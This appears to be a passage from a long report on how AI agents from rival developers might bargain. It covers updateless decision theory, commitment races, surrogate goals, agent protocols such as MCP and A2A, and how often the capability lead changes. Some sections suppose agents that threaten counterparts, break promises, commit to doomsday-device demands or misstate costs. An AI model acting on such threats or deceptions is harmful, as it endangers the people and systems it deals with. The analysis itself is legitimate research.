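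Developers could avoid this by agreeing on a prior for all their agents. But each developer would want a prior that made its own agent the likely winner, so choosing the prior is a bargaining problem too.

The prior also has to cover the kinds of counterpart an agent may meet. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With the sums in Nesov's puzzle, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega is below 33%. A developer would have to estimate how many counterparts will reward an agent that shares and how many will take advantage of it.

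*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) makes the puzzle harder by having Omega return a week later and ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Demski points out that the prior still gives each side of the coin an even chance, so the calculation again favours paying. An agent that Omega visited every week for a year would pay $5,200 because of one toss that it knew it had lost.

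A lasting market lead resembles that single toss. An updateless agent whose developer had pulled ahead would have to give up part of its gains in trade after trade. The developer may not be updateless itself, so it could retrain the agent once it saw the cost in its accounts.

### Can updateless agents still clash?

Martín Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that people are too optimistic when they dismiss the danger of conflict between superintelligent AIs on the ground that such systems would be updateless.

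An updateless agent must decide in advance how much its actions should depend on what it learns about others. If it adapts to a stubborn counterpart, it avoids a damaging fight, but counterparts then have a reason to be stubborn. If it refuses to adapt, nobody gains by bullying it, but it may clash with an agent that also refuses. No rule gives the right balance for every set of beliefs, so agents with different priors can choose incompatible policies. Developers with different ideas of fairness face a similar problem. An agent that commits permanently may also be unable to correct a bad prior.

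In the discussion of the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, replied that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information. They respond to each new fact as their earlier selves would have wanted, so learning does not spoil their cooperation. Soto agreed but said his argument already allowed for this, because two agents can both welcome a fact and still plan to respond to it differently.

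Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. He compares the situation to the board game Go, where improving a program makes it better at beating humans but no better at beating a copy of itself. Smarter agents may find better ways to coordinate, but they may also find better ways to take a little more than their share. Still, he thinks most deliberation by such agents will probably be safe in practice.

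Another commenter proposed that agents choose a policy by using what they work out by reasoning and ignoring what they observe. They would never have a reason to stop thinking to protect a commitment. The commenter accepted that such agents would miss some favourable bargains about questions that calculation can settle. Soto answered that the boundary between observation and reasoning is not sharp, and that other agents might exploit agents that respected it.

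Another suggestion was to make unfair demands unprofitable without always refusing them. Suppose Alice thinks 50 units each is fair, and Bob demands 60. If Alice accepts his demand four times in five, he receives 48 on average, less than if he had asked for 50, so he has a reason to move towards her idea of fairness. But if he doesn't move, Alice averages only 32, and together they lose an average of 20 of the 100 units. Updateless agents may therefore be able to limit the losses from having different priors, but they would do better with a shared one.

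### Possibilities that nobody had considered

A prior may leave out an important possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) what an updateless agent should do when it discovers such a possibility.

One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each would rather the other swerved. Here, one driver moves first and can predict what the other, Alice, will do. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she does not, −1 if she swerves after the predictor does not, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor who foresees that Alice will never swerve will swerve first, so a policy of never swerving gets her 0.

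A "crazy" predictor never swerves, whatever Alice does. If Alice's prior probability of facing this type is *p*, her expected payoff from never swerving is −10*p*. Her expected payoff from swerving whenever the predictor drives on is −1, because a normal predictor will foresee this and drive on too. Alice should therefore be willing to swerve if *p* is above 10%.

Suppose Alice had never thought of crazy predictors when she committed to never swerving, and the possibility occurs to her only after the predictor drives on. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan, even if it will crash. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had if it had known of the possibility, and follows the best policy under that prior. If Alice decides she should have given crazy predictors a probability of one half, never swerving was worth −5 under that prior, so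 she swerves.

A normal predictor can exploit this by driving on just to make Alice think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and gets −1, although she would have got 0 if the predictor had known she was closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent with growing awareness cannot always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from such manipulation. They would accept the risk. In a reply to a reader of *Open-minded updatelessness*, they again argue that Alice should not keep judging her commitments by a prior that left out what she now knows.

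Soto thinks open-mindedness does not remove the conflict between adapting and standing firm, but may help to identify safer forms of partial commitment.

Open-mindedness also gives a winner a way to avoid sharing. An agent that has won the 100 units might discover a consideration that would have raised its prior chance of winning from 50% to 90%, and then refuse to hand over half. Some of these discoveries would be genuine, but the agent's developer would have a strong reason to look for them, and the losing side would struggle to tell whether they were sound. Moorhouse's clause for cancelling unwise deals has the same weakness.

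### The race to commit first

Ignorance can also lead agents to commit separately before they have had a chance to agree. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver has to swerve or crash. Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), argues that agents which care only about consequences will often want to commit as soon as possible, because whoever commits first can shape the behaviour of those who learn of it later. In a commitment race, each party hurries to commit before it learns what the others have done.

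Agents can end up in such a race even if they don't meet until years later, because the race depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits. Kokotajlo counts becoming updateless as a particularly large commitment, since it settles an agent's response to many future situations at once. Agents that become updateless early to avoid being bullied may do so before thinking carefully about whom they will meet.

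In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One thinks demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives is bullying. The other judges bullying by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. They meet years later and end up at war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can recommend similar divisions and still be incompatible. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units. The first has square-root utility, the second values every unit equally, and each gets nothing without a deal. A new calculation shows that the Nash solution gives the first agent 33.3 units and the second 66.7, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 38.2 and 61.8. If each agent insists on the solution that favours it, their demands total 104.9 units, and they could end up in conflict over a difference of less than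 5 units.

One objection is that intelligent agents would see such a disaster coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit first may make them act before they are wise enough to see it. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He replies that an AI could alter its own code, which would make extreme commitments easier to make and to believe. He is not certain that the problem is serious. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless himself, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

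Torges's argument that ignorance makes agreement easier is compatible with Kokotajlo's concern, because the two involve different kinds of ignorance. Torges hopes developers will not know whom a rule favours, while the danger in a commitment race comes from not knowing what the other side has already promised.

Two agents that can commit to demands in advance may both end up with nothing because each thinks the other probably hasn't committed. Suppose they are dividing 100 units. If neither commits, they split the units equally. If only one commits to demanding 60, the other accepts 40. If both do, they get nothing. An agent that thinks there is a 15% chance that its counterpart has committed expects 51 units from committing and 48.5 from waiting, so it commits. If both agents make this estimate, both commit and get nothing. Each would have waited if it had put the chance above 20%.

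A joint agreement avoids this danger because both sides see the same terms and neither is bound until the other accepts. It might forbid any agent to commit to a demand before checking what its counterpart has committed to. But an agreement cannot restrain a developer that does not join. Planned talks may even start a race if each developer publicly commits to its own terms before the talks begin.

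Agents could try to manage without an agreement by making their commitments conditional. For example, each might demand 60 unless it finds the other has made an incompatible commitment. The 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that this may not work. An agent may fear that others will make high demands if they know it will back down, and so make its own demand unconditional.

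### What to commit to early

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), DiGiovanni describes what two AI agents can do before they make their demands. Each agent will eventually commit to one program, which sets the agent's demands and what the agent does if bargaining fails. Bargaining itself begins once each agent knows which program the other has chosen.

A program can respond to the other agent's program. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Before settling on a program, an agent can prepare, for instance by thinking more or developing better ways to prove its commitments. It can also commit to some limits on the program it will later use, and decide what to find out about the other side's commitments.

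DiGiovanni suggests that an agent may do best to make partial commitments early and choose its program later. For example, it might hand its future decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. It might also have strong norms of impartial bargaining written into a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave and that outsiders could audit. Such norms rule out some self-serving demands without fixing anyone's share.

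Alice may still worry that Bob will commit to a high demand while she is preparing. She could stop receiving information about his commitments and tell him so. Bob would then have less reason to make an early demand, because it could not influence her. The risk is that Bob might do the same, and both might commit without knowing what the other had done.

DiGiovanni's model allows for the mutual mistake in the 15% example because, unlike many models in game theory, it does not require the agents to predict each other correctly or settle into an equilibrium. But it covers only two agents at a time. It also assumes every commitment is fully credible and neither agent has private information, and it leaves out developers' choices. It therefore shows what agents might do with time before bargaining, but not whether competing companies could agree on how to use that time.

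The Center's agenda concerns safe Pareto improvements, which leave no party worse off. Agents can put off some of these until after they have chosen their demands. Suppose two agents are deciding what values to give a successor. One demands half of the influence, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They can keep these demands but add that, if both are willing to renegotiate, they will fight for control without such devices. They can do this as long as neither has already committed to something that rules it out.

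Agents may have to give their successors surrogate goals, which deflect threats, much earlier, before any demands are set. According to the agenda, an agent that sets its demands first knows that any threat will fall on something it does not care about, so it can risk demanding more. If the successor receives the surrogate goal first, it already cares about the new target when it sets the demands.

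An agent may also have become greedier even if its demands do not depend on whether its counterpart joins in. Suppose it demands 60% either way, but would have demanded only 50% if it had never expected the counterpart to join. It would fail a stricter test that compares these two demands. Researchers do not yet know whether counterparts will insist on this test. If they do, adopting surrogate goals before making any demands becomes more important.

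These findings support a narrower early agreement than the one Torges proposes. Developers could agree to keep their agents from binding themselves too soon, and leave the division of gains open. Such an agreement may be easier to reach because it does not directly give anyone a larger share, though a developer whose agents could commit fastest would lose an advantage. A ban on all early commitments would go too far, since it could also delay useful ones. Developers also cannot safely leave the matter to current AI models, because the Center's researchers found, though only informally, that the models mostly reason poorly about these methods.

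### Torges, constitutional theory and updateless agents

Torges, the constitutional economists and the decision theorists all look for conditions in which parties will choose a rule that does not favour them, but they differ in what knowledge they ask the parties to set aside and when.

| | Torges | Constitutional theory | Updateless agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the ignorance comes from | Developers cannot yet foresee which rule will favour them | General and lasting rules make people's interests hard to predict | The agent sets aside what it knows and reasons from a prior |
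| Whose prior counts | Each developer's beliefs when it agrees | Each person's beliefs when choosing the constitution | The prior that the agent started with or works out later |
| What makes a party comply | A party that leaves loses the benefit of coordination | The rule is hard to change, and a breakdown would be costly | The agent's own way of making decisions |
| Whether delay is costly | Yes, because developers learn their positions | Less so, if the rule still applies widely and for long enough | Not for an agent with a suitable prior, but costly while developers are still choosing the prior |

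The differences matter most once a developer knows that it is ahead. By then, on Torges's account, the best opportunity to agree on rules has passed, although the leader's rivals may concede because they have little choice. The leader might still accept an impartial rule if it covered many kinds of trade, lasted for decades or took effect after a delay. An updateless agent would share even under a narrow rule that took effect at once, if its prior came from a time when the race was still undecided.

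But a developer that already leads has little reason to build such an agent. The decision theorists' proposal works best if developers choose the agents' priors before they know whom the rules will favour, and the agents later keep the bargain even if they do know. Developers could then postpone many details they do not yet understand. For example, they could agree now on even odds and have their agents work out fair divisions when needed.

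A prior of even odds would still favour whoever was likely to lose, so developers would have to agree on it before anyone had a clear lead. Developers would also need to check later versions of each other's agents, because any company able to retrain its agent could replace the agreed prior with one that suited it better.

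## What the agent standards of 2024 to 2026 have and have not settled

Whether developers agree on a rule in advance or rely on updateless agents, their agents need a way to find each other and exchange offers. AI companies have agreed on much of this since late 2024, but they have agreed on less about shopping and payment.

### Who proposed the standards and who controls them

Before Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, developers had to write separate software to connect an AI system to each new data source, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). MCP gives them one format for connecting an agent to databases and other tools. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports that within about a year ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported MCP, and developers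 were running more than 10,000 public servers that offered data or tools through it. By July 2026 developers were downloading its software kits over 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could hand tasks to each other. Two months later it gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026.

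Shopping has two competing standards. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in autumn 2025, and Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which it developed with several retailers. Some companies work with both. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI had already promised to bring Shopify, one of Google's partners, into its own system, and Google's *Under the Hood* lists Stripe among UCP's endorsers.

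| Standard | What it covers | Proposer | Date | Other backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | An agent's access to tools and data | Anthropic | November 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft |
| A2A | Messages and tasks between agents | Google | April 2025 | Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, SAP |
| ACP | Buying inside an AI application | OpenAI and Stripe | Autumn 2025 | Shopify |
| UCP | Shopping, from search to after-sales | Google and retailers | January 2026 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Stripe |
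| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Proof that a user authorised a purchase | Google | By January 2026 | PayPal |

Merit Systems' *UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol)* mentions two more payment protocols, x402 and MPP, which let an agent pay any service directly.

MCP and A2A now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up within the Linux Foundation in December 2025. By the time A2A joined in August 2026, the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The Stack reports that eight founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, paid $350,000 each for influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of projects. Each has a representative on the technical committee that reviews proposals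 for new projects.

That money doesn't buy control of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under the project's rules, two lead maintainers can veto any decision. Only they can propose changes to the rules, and each change needs the support of two-thirds of a larger core group. Maintainers serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog names Den Delimarsky, who works at Anthropic, as one of the two lead maintainers, and an Amazon engineer as a new member of the core group.

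A2A's steering committee, by contrast, has eight seats that belong to companies. Agentic Portal's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, a copy of the project's rules, lists Microsoft, Cisco, Salesforce and IBM among those companies, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. UCP's council, which has up to sixteen seats, does not include OpenAI either. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the five founders on the council in April 2026.

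NIST, the American standards agency, started an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes plans to help industry write standards, support open-source protocols and advance research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked the public about security, identity and authorisation, but not about how agents should bargain.

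### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the purchasing agent from the earlier example is looking for the machine part, and both its company and the seller use A2A.

The sales agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed address on its company's website. The card describes the agent's skills, the formats it accepts and how other agents can log in (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). A2A has no standard directory of cards, so the purchasing agent has to know where to look. It also has no common vocabulary for skills, so the purchasing agent must judge whether a seller of "industrial components" is likely to stock this part. Perhaps few companies use cards publicly yet. Lumar's *A2A agent card* reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have built A2A into their platforms, but that Lumar could not verify any publisher of a card on the open web.

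The card may also be fake. An attacker can copy a trusted company's card and change only the address, so that orders go to the attacker. A digital signature lets the purchasing agent check that nobody has altered the card since the owner of the key signed it. As Ghumare stresses, the buyer must still decide whether to trust that owner.

The purchasing agent then sends a message, perhaps an offer of $75. The sales agent can respond by opening a task with an identification number and a fixed set of possible states, such as "working", "input required" and "completed". The sales agent might also use MCP to check its company's stock. The purchasing agent can follow the task's state, but A2A's designers assume that neither agent can see the other's model, memory or plans. Updateless agents would need to know more about each other before they could share.

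The standards don't help the two agents settle the price. The purchasing agent can still insist on $80 and the sales agent on $90, each in a valid message, until one of them breaks off talks. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that MCP and A2A specify how agents connect and exchange messages but don't ensure that the resulting deal is efficient or leaves both sides better off.

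If the agents agree, the sales agent can pause the task until it receives a credential or a person's approval. Pausing the task does not authorise anything, and an agent must not assume that a credential for one step also covers later ones. Payment takes place outside A2A. Digital Applied (2026) describes AP2 as a cryptographic chain of proof that the agent acted with its user's consent. UCP can cover the order, delivery and after-sales service.

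Proof of consent doesn't make an agent keep its other promises. The sales agent could offer a discount on the next order and later refuse to honour it, or threaten to stop supplying the part unless the buyer pays more. A2A lets the agent mark a task as failed or rejected, but has no penalty for breaking a promise and no rule for responding to a threat. The companies would have to rely on their contracts, payment providers and the courts. When Google donated A2A in 2025, it listed reputation and delegated authority among the subjects that future standards should cover.

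As of October 2026, the published descriptions of these standards contain no agreed rule for bargaining between agents from different developers, and NIST's announcement does not propose one. Individual companies may have private rules. Demand for a common rule may still be low. Most shops post fixed prices, which leaves a shopping agent little to bargain over, and many of the A2A deployments the foundation describes hand work to a partner. For example, Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A to pass long tasks to agents inside apps.

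### How agents bargain without a common rule

Albayaydh and Zhao tested how agents bargain by themselves. In one task, two agents divided two goods between them, with 100 units of each good available. In the basic version, one agent valued each unit of the first good at 2 and each unit of the second at 1, while the other agent had the opposite values. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, each gains 200, for a total of 400. If they split both goods equally, each gains 150, for a total of 300, or 75% as much.

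The agents either talked freely or had to make offers in a fixed format. In a third version, software also checked every message before delivering it. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations of each kind with two fairly small Llama models, each negotiating only with a copy of itself. The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents captured when they reached a deal, with the standard deviation in brackets.

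| Way of bargaining | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% (10.2) | 76.1% (9.3) |
| Fixed format | 75.8% (15.2) | 83.5% (6.6) |
| Fixed format with checks | 78.2% (8.3) | 82.8% (5.8) |

In the basic version, agents that talked freely did about as well as they would have with an equal split. The fixed format helped the larger model find better trades. The checks mainly made the results more consistent, much more so for the smaller model. Almost all the negotiations ended in a deal, even in free conversation. The smaller model seemed to fail in three of its 30 attempts, but the researchers found from the transcripts that two of these had ended in agreements that their software missed.

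In the basic version, the best outcome gives both agents the same gain, so neither has to lose for the other to win, but the agents still missed gains. A dispute like the one between $80 and $90 would probably be harder, particularly for agents from different developers, a pairing Albayaydh and Zhao did not test.

Another test used an auction in which three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, an agent can't do better than to bid its true value. With Llama 4 Scout, the winning agent bid 90 in all 30 auctions. With Llama 3.1, it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The agent that valued the item most always won, so the results alone would not have revealed the difference. Developers could similarly agree on a rule that rewards honesty and find that some agents don't respond to it as intended.

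Albayaydh and Zhao suggest adding their formats to A2A as an optional extension, but even a format can favour one side. One of their draft conditions, which looks like a routine check for errors, is that the shares the two agents claim in their latest offers must not add up to more than the whole. Read literally, this means that if the purchasing agent opens by claiming 80% of the gain, the sales agent can't reply with a claim above 20%. The agent that makes the first offer would have a large advantage.

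A similar problem would arise if agents chose a bargaining rule the way they now choose a message format. An A2A card lists the formats an agent accepts in order of preference, and the other agent takes the first one it can use. The order hardly matters now because every format must support the same functions. But if the sales agent's card listed bargaining rules with its $90 rule first, a purchasing agent that could follow either the $90 rule or the $80 rule would pay $90. The purchasing agent's developer would then have a reason to build an agent that could follow only the $80 rule, like the learning agents described earlier that did better because they could not switch.

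### Did rivals agree faster where less was at stake?

If Torges is right, competitors should agree more easily on a standard when they can't tell whom it will favour. A format for connecting agents to databases gives no developer an obvious advantage, but a commerce standard can affect which company deals with the customer, sells the advertising and learns what the customer buys. Forrester's *Agentic Commerce’s Success Centers On Overcoming Key Frontiers In Consumer Trust* describes Google and OpenAI as racing for platform advantage. Forrester expects the personalised offers in Google's commerce standard to support advertising.

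The record mostly fits this prediction. Anthropic's competitors built MCP into their own products within about a year, and IBM gave up its alternative to A2A after four months. In commerce, Google released a competing standard about three months after OpenAI and Stripe released theirs, and Digital Applied still described the two as separate in June 2026.

By another measure, however, commerce moved faster, since Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Stripe joined UCP's council less than four months after Google launched the standard. Still, joining commits a company to very little, and Amazon gained a say in a rival's standard without having to share its customers. Eight months before it joined, Amazon had blocked the automated programs that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use to read websites. The newsletter writer kenhuangus points out that Amazon has not opened its marketplace to outside agents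 either.

Every proposer knew its general position. Anthropic was already a leading AI developer when it released MCP, Google had its search engine and cloud business, and OpenAI had ChatGPT. In commerce, both sides proposed standards that suited what they already owned. ACP began as a way to buy things inside ChatGPT, while Google offers UCP checkout through its search engine and its Gemini assistant. This part of the record supports Torges, since companies that know their positions can be expected to want different rules. MCP suggests that a strong company can still get its rivals to agree to its standard if the standard doesn't put them at much of a disadvantage.

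Competitors even accepted MCP while Anthropic controlled it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all supported it before Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, although the foundation argues that a standard backed by direct competitors can hold together only if no single participant controls it. The donation left MCP's governance unchanged. The project had no formal procedures for proposing changes until July 2025, eight months after launch (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Competitors probably risked little, because MCP is open source and they could have developed their own version if Anthropic had abused its control.

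Agreement on MCP may also have been easier because connecting an agent to a database is much simpler than completing a purchase. A purchase can involve a shopper, a shop, an AI company, a bank and a card network, all of whom have to deal with fraud and refunds. Commerce standards would therefore take longer even if nobody were competing for the customer.

MCP also had a head start. Once thousands of servers used it, a developer that chose another format would have cut its agents off from them. In the concert game, this is like learning that the other player has already bought the tickets. But OpenAI and Stripe were first in commerce with ACP, and Google launched a rival, UCP, about three months later. Being first is evidently not enough, though ACP had little time to attract a following before UCP appeared.

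Companies may also feel little pressure to choose between the two commerce standards, UCP and ACP. Both can run over MCP, and firms such as Stripe work with both. Digital Applied presents them as parts of one system, in which UCP builds the shopping cart and ACP makes the payment, although both also handle checkout. If supporting both takes little work, their continued separation is weak evidence of a serious conflict.

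The comparison therefore gives the timing argument some support, but it cannot isolate the effect of not knowing who would benefit, because the companies that agreed easily also had less at stake, as with the early internet standards. Isolating that effect would require a high-stakes standard whose winners nobody could foresee, and none of these standards meets both conditions.

A rule for dividing gains would affect what each side earns from every trade, so the stakes would be high. Developers whose agents both buy and sell might still be unsure whom it would favour. They could propose a rule to the Agentic AI Foundation's technical committee, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all have a representative, and test it as an optional A2A extension. It would be easy to check that an agent uses the extension's message format, but harder to check that it follows the rule, because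 a company can misstate its costs or the value of a part in a correctly formatted message.

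## How soon AI developers learn who is ahead, and what that knowledge does

AI developers learn more about whom a rule would favour with each new model and each quarter's sales. If Torges is right that ignorance makes agreement easier, the time they have left to agree while it is easier depends on how much they still don't know. A company may be sure it is among the leaders without knowing which of them will be first next year.

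### How often the lead changes

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took first place. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of this record: GPT-4 was an unusual leap that rivals needed a long time to match, and competition has since become much fiercer.

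Many of these models overtook only an older model from the same company. The next table counts companies instead, using the release dates and scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Company with the highest score | Took the lead | Days in front |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 200 |
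| Google | March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Still ahead in mid-August |

The lead changed between companies nine times in a little over two years, or about four times a year. This is far more often than in the earlier example of two developers, where the chance of a change was 20% or 40% a year. If two equal developers swapped places at random four times a year on average, today's leader would have a 51% chance of being ahead six months from now.

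But OpenAI was in front for 80% of the days between February 2024 and June 2026, and each time it lost the lead, it regained it within three months. In the market-share example, a developer stops accepting an equal split once it has more than a 58% chance of being the larger. A company that expected to be in front 80% of the time would therefore reject an equal split, even if it often fell behind briefly. Despite the frequent changes, developers know more about who will be ahead than the seven-week figure suggests, though OpenAI's past record doesn't guarantee that it will keep recovering.

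Even today, sometimes nobody can be sure which developer is ahead. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on the index by 161 to 160. One later edition of the index has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and another has Fable 5 ahead by 0.8. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and acknowledges that some leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

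OpenAI's next flagship model put the company ahead for the time being. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the model a score of 167, which is 4 or 5 points above Fable 5. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that lead equals roughly four months of progress.

### Who belongs to the leading group

Developers know more about which of them could plausibly take the lead. The table shows the best model each had released by mid-August 2026. The last column is a new calculation of how long before that release another model first reached the same score.

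| Developer | Best model | Score (90% interval) | Months behind the first model at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9) | – |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7 to 159.7) | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2 to 159.6) | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 (154.6 to 158.3) | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5 to 158.3) | 6 |
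| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 (153.5 to 157.2) | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4 to 157.8) | 6 |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the index since GPT-4 came out. Google's entry in the table is one of its smaller models, so it probably understates what the company can do. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every leading model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed them by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimate that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found the previous October.

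If a rule gave a larger share to whichever developer had the best model, Anthropic and OpenAI could each expect to be ahead for part of the time it was in force. Meta could expect to be behind for most of that time, so it would oppose the rule from the start, however unpredictable the contest between the other two. Similarly, the delegates to the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia couldn't foresee which party would govern, but they knew which states were small. Uncertainty about who will be ahead may therefore help the leading developers agree with one another without making an agreement among all developers any easier.

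Developers of open-weight models can't make users keep the rule, because anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it.

Models often differ less on particular tasks than on the general index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds the top 15 models as little as 3 percentage points apart on each of the benchmarks it covers in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. On another test, in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google rank 10th to 15th with ratings between 1,730 and 1,753, each with a margin of error of around 20 points. A developer of purchasing agents could be near the top on one such test and in the middle on another. It could not predict from either result how its agents will bargain, since Liang and Xu found that the same model can win most of the gain when bargaining with one counterpart and little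 with the next.

These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, so a developer with a strong unreleased model may know it is pulling ahead months before its rivals do.

### Revenue

Sales are harder to compare because the figures come from executives and unnamed sources rather than audited accounts. Most describe annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year. Sherwood News (2026) reports in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025.

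By August 2026 the order seemed to have changed. The Business Times reported that month that OpenAI had passed $40 billion, while Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put Anthropic at more than $65 billion at the end of July. At the end of September, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that OpenAI had almost reached $70 billion, again citing unnamed sources. If all these figures were right, Anthropic overtook OpenAI and OpenAI then caught up within about two months. But a rise from $40 billion to $70 billion in seven weeks would be extraordinary, and the two OpenAI figures may not measure the same thing.

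The figures suggest that market position has been less predictable than capability. In 2025, a forecaster who looked only at the benchmark record would have correctly expected OpenAI to stay in front for most of the following year, but one who assumed its lead in sales would continue could have been badly wrong by the summer of 2026.

Total revenue is still a poor guide to how a bargaining rule would affect a company, because it includes subscriptions and software tools unrelated to trading by agents. A developer can know its exact revenue and have little idea what share of future trades its agents will handle, or whether those agents will be buying or selling. Once agents trade in large numbers, developers will learn this from their transaction records.

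### Could a lead become permanent?

If AI systems speed up AI research, the company with the best system may be able to build the next one faster. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its own software, according to the newsletter writer heeki's summary of internal company data. A leader could also keep the best research help to itself. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* reports that Anthropic set Fable 5 to block suspected frontier-model requests or pass them to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

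So far this hasn't produced a lasting lead. The best score on Epoch's index has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, even as AI systems wrote more and more of the code. This is weak evidence against a runaway lead, because writing code is one part of research, the effect could appear late, and an index built from benchmarks might not show it.

Rivals also copy the leaders. The best open models that run on an ordinary graphics card lag the leading models by a year or less, and Epoch AI concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. A leader that withholds access gives others a reason to depend on it less. After Anthropic and the American government both restricted what people could do with frontier models in mid-2026, The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* described businesses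 and states as hurrying to secure AI that nobody else could cut off.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the leader is 5 points ahead on the index and its rival gains 14 points a year through its own research. The rival also closes half the gap each year by copying, which adds 2.5 points. To keep its 5-point lead permanently, the leader has to gain 16.5 points a year, 18% more than the rival gains from its own research. If AI assistance lets the leader improve faster than that, the gap widens, and a wider gap may make the assistance even more valuable.

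Even a large advantage in computing power has produced only a short lead. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* says the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and estimates that this gives it a lead of about seven months. If capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, a doubling would add only about two months. Transformer still argues that a short lead matters, because it gives the government and companies time to prepare defences before others gain the same capabilities.

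In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong goes further, arguing that if the top model's edge over the pack has shrunk from 26% to 6%, the winner will not take all. The short leads support his conclusion better than these percentages do, because the ECI has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every score would shrink each percentage lead without changing the models.

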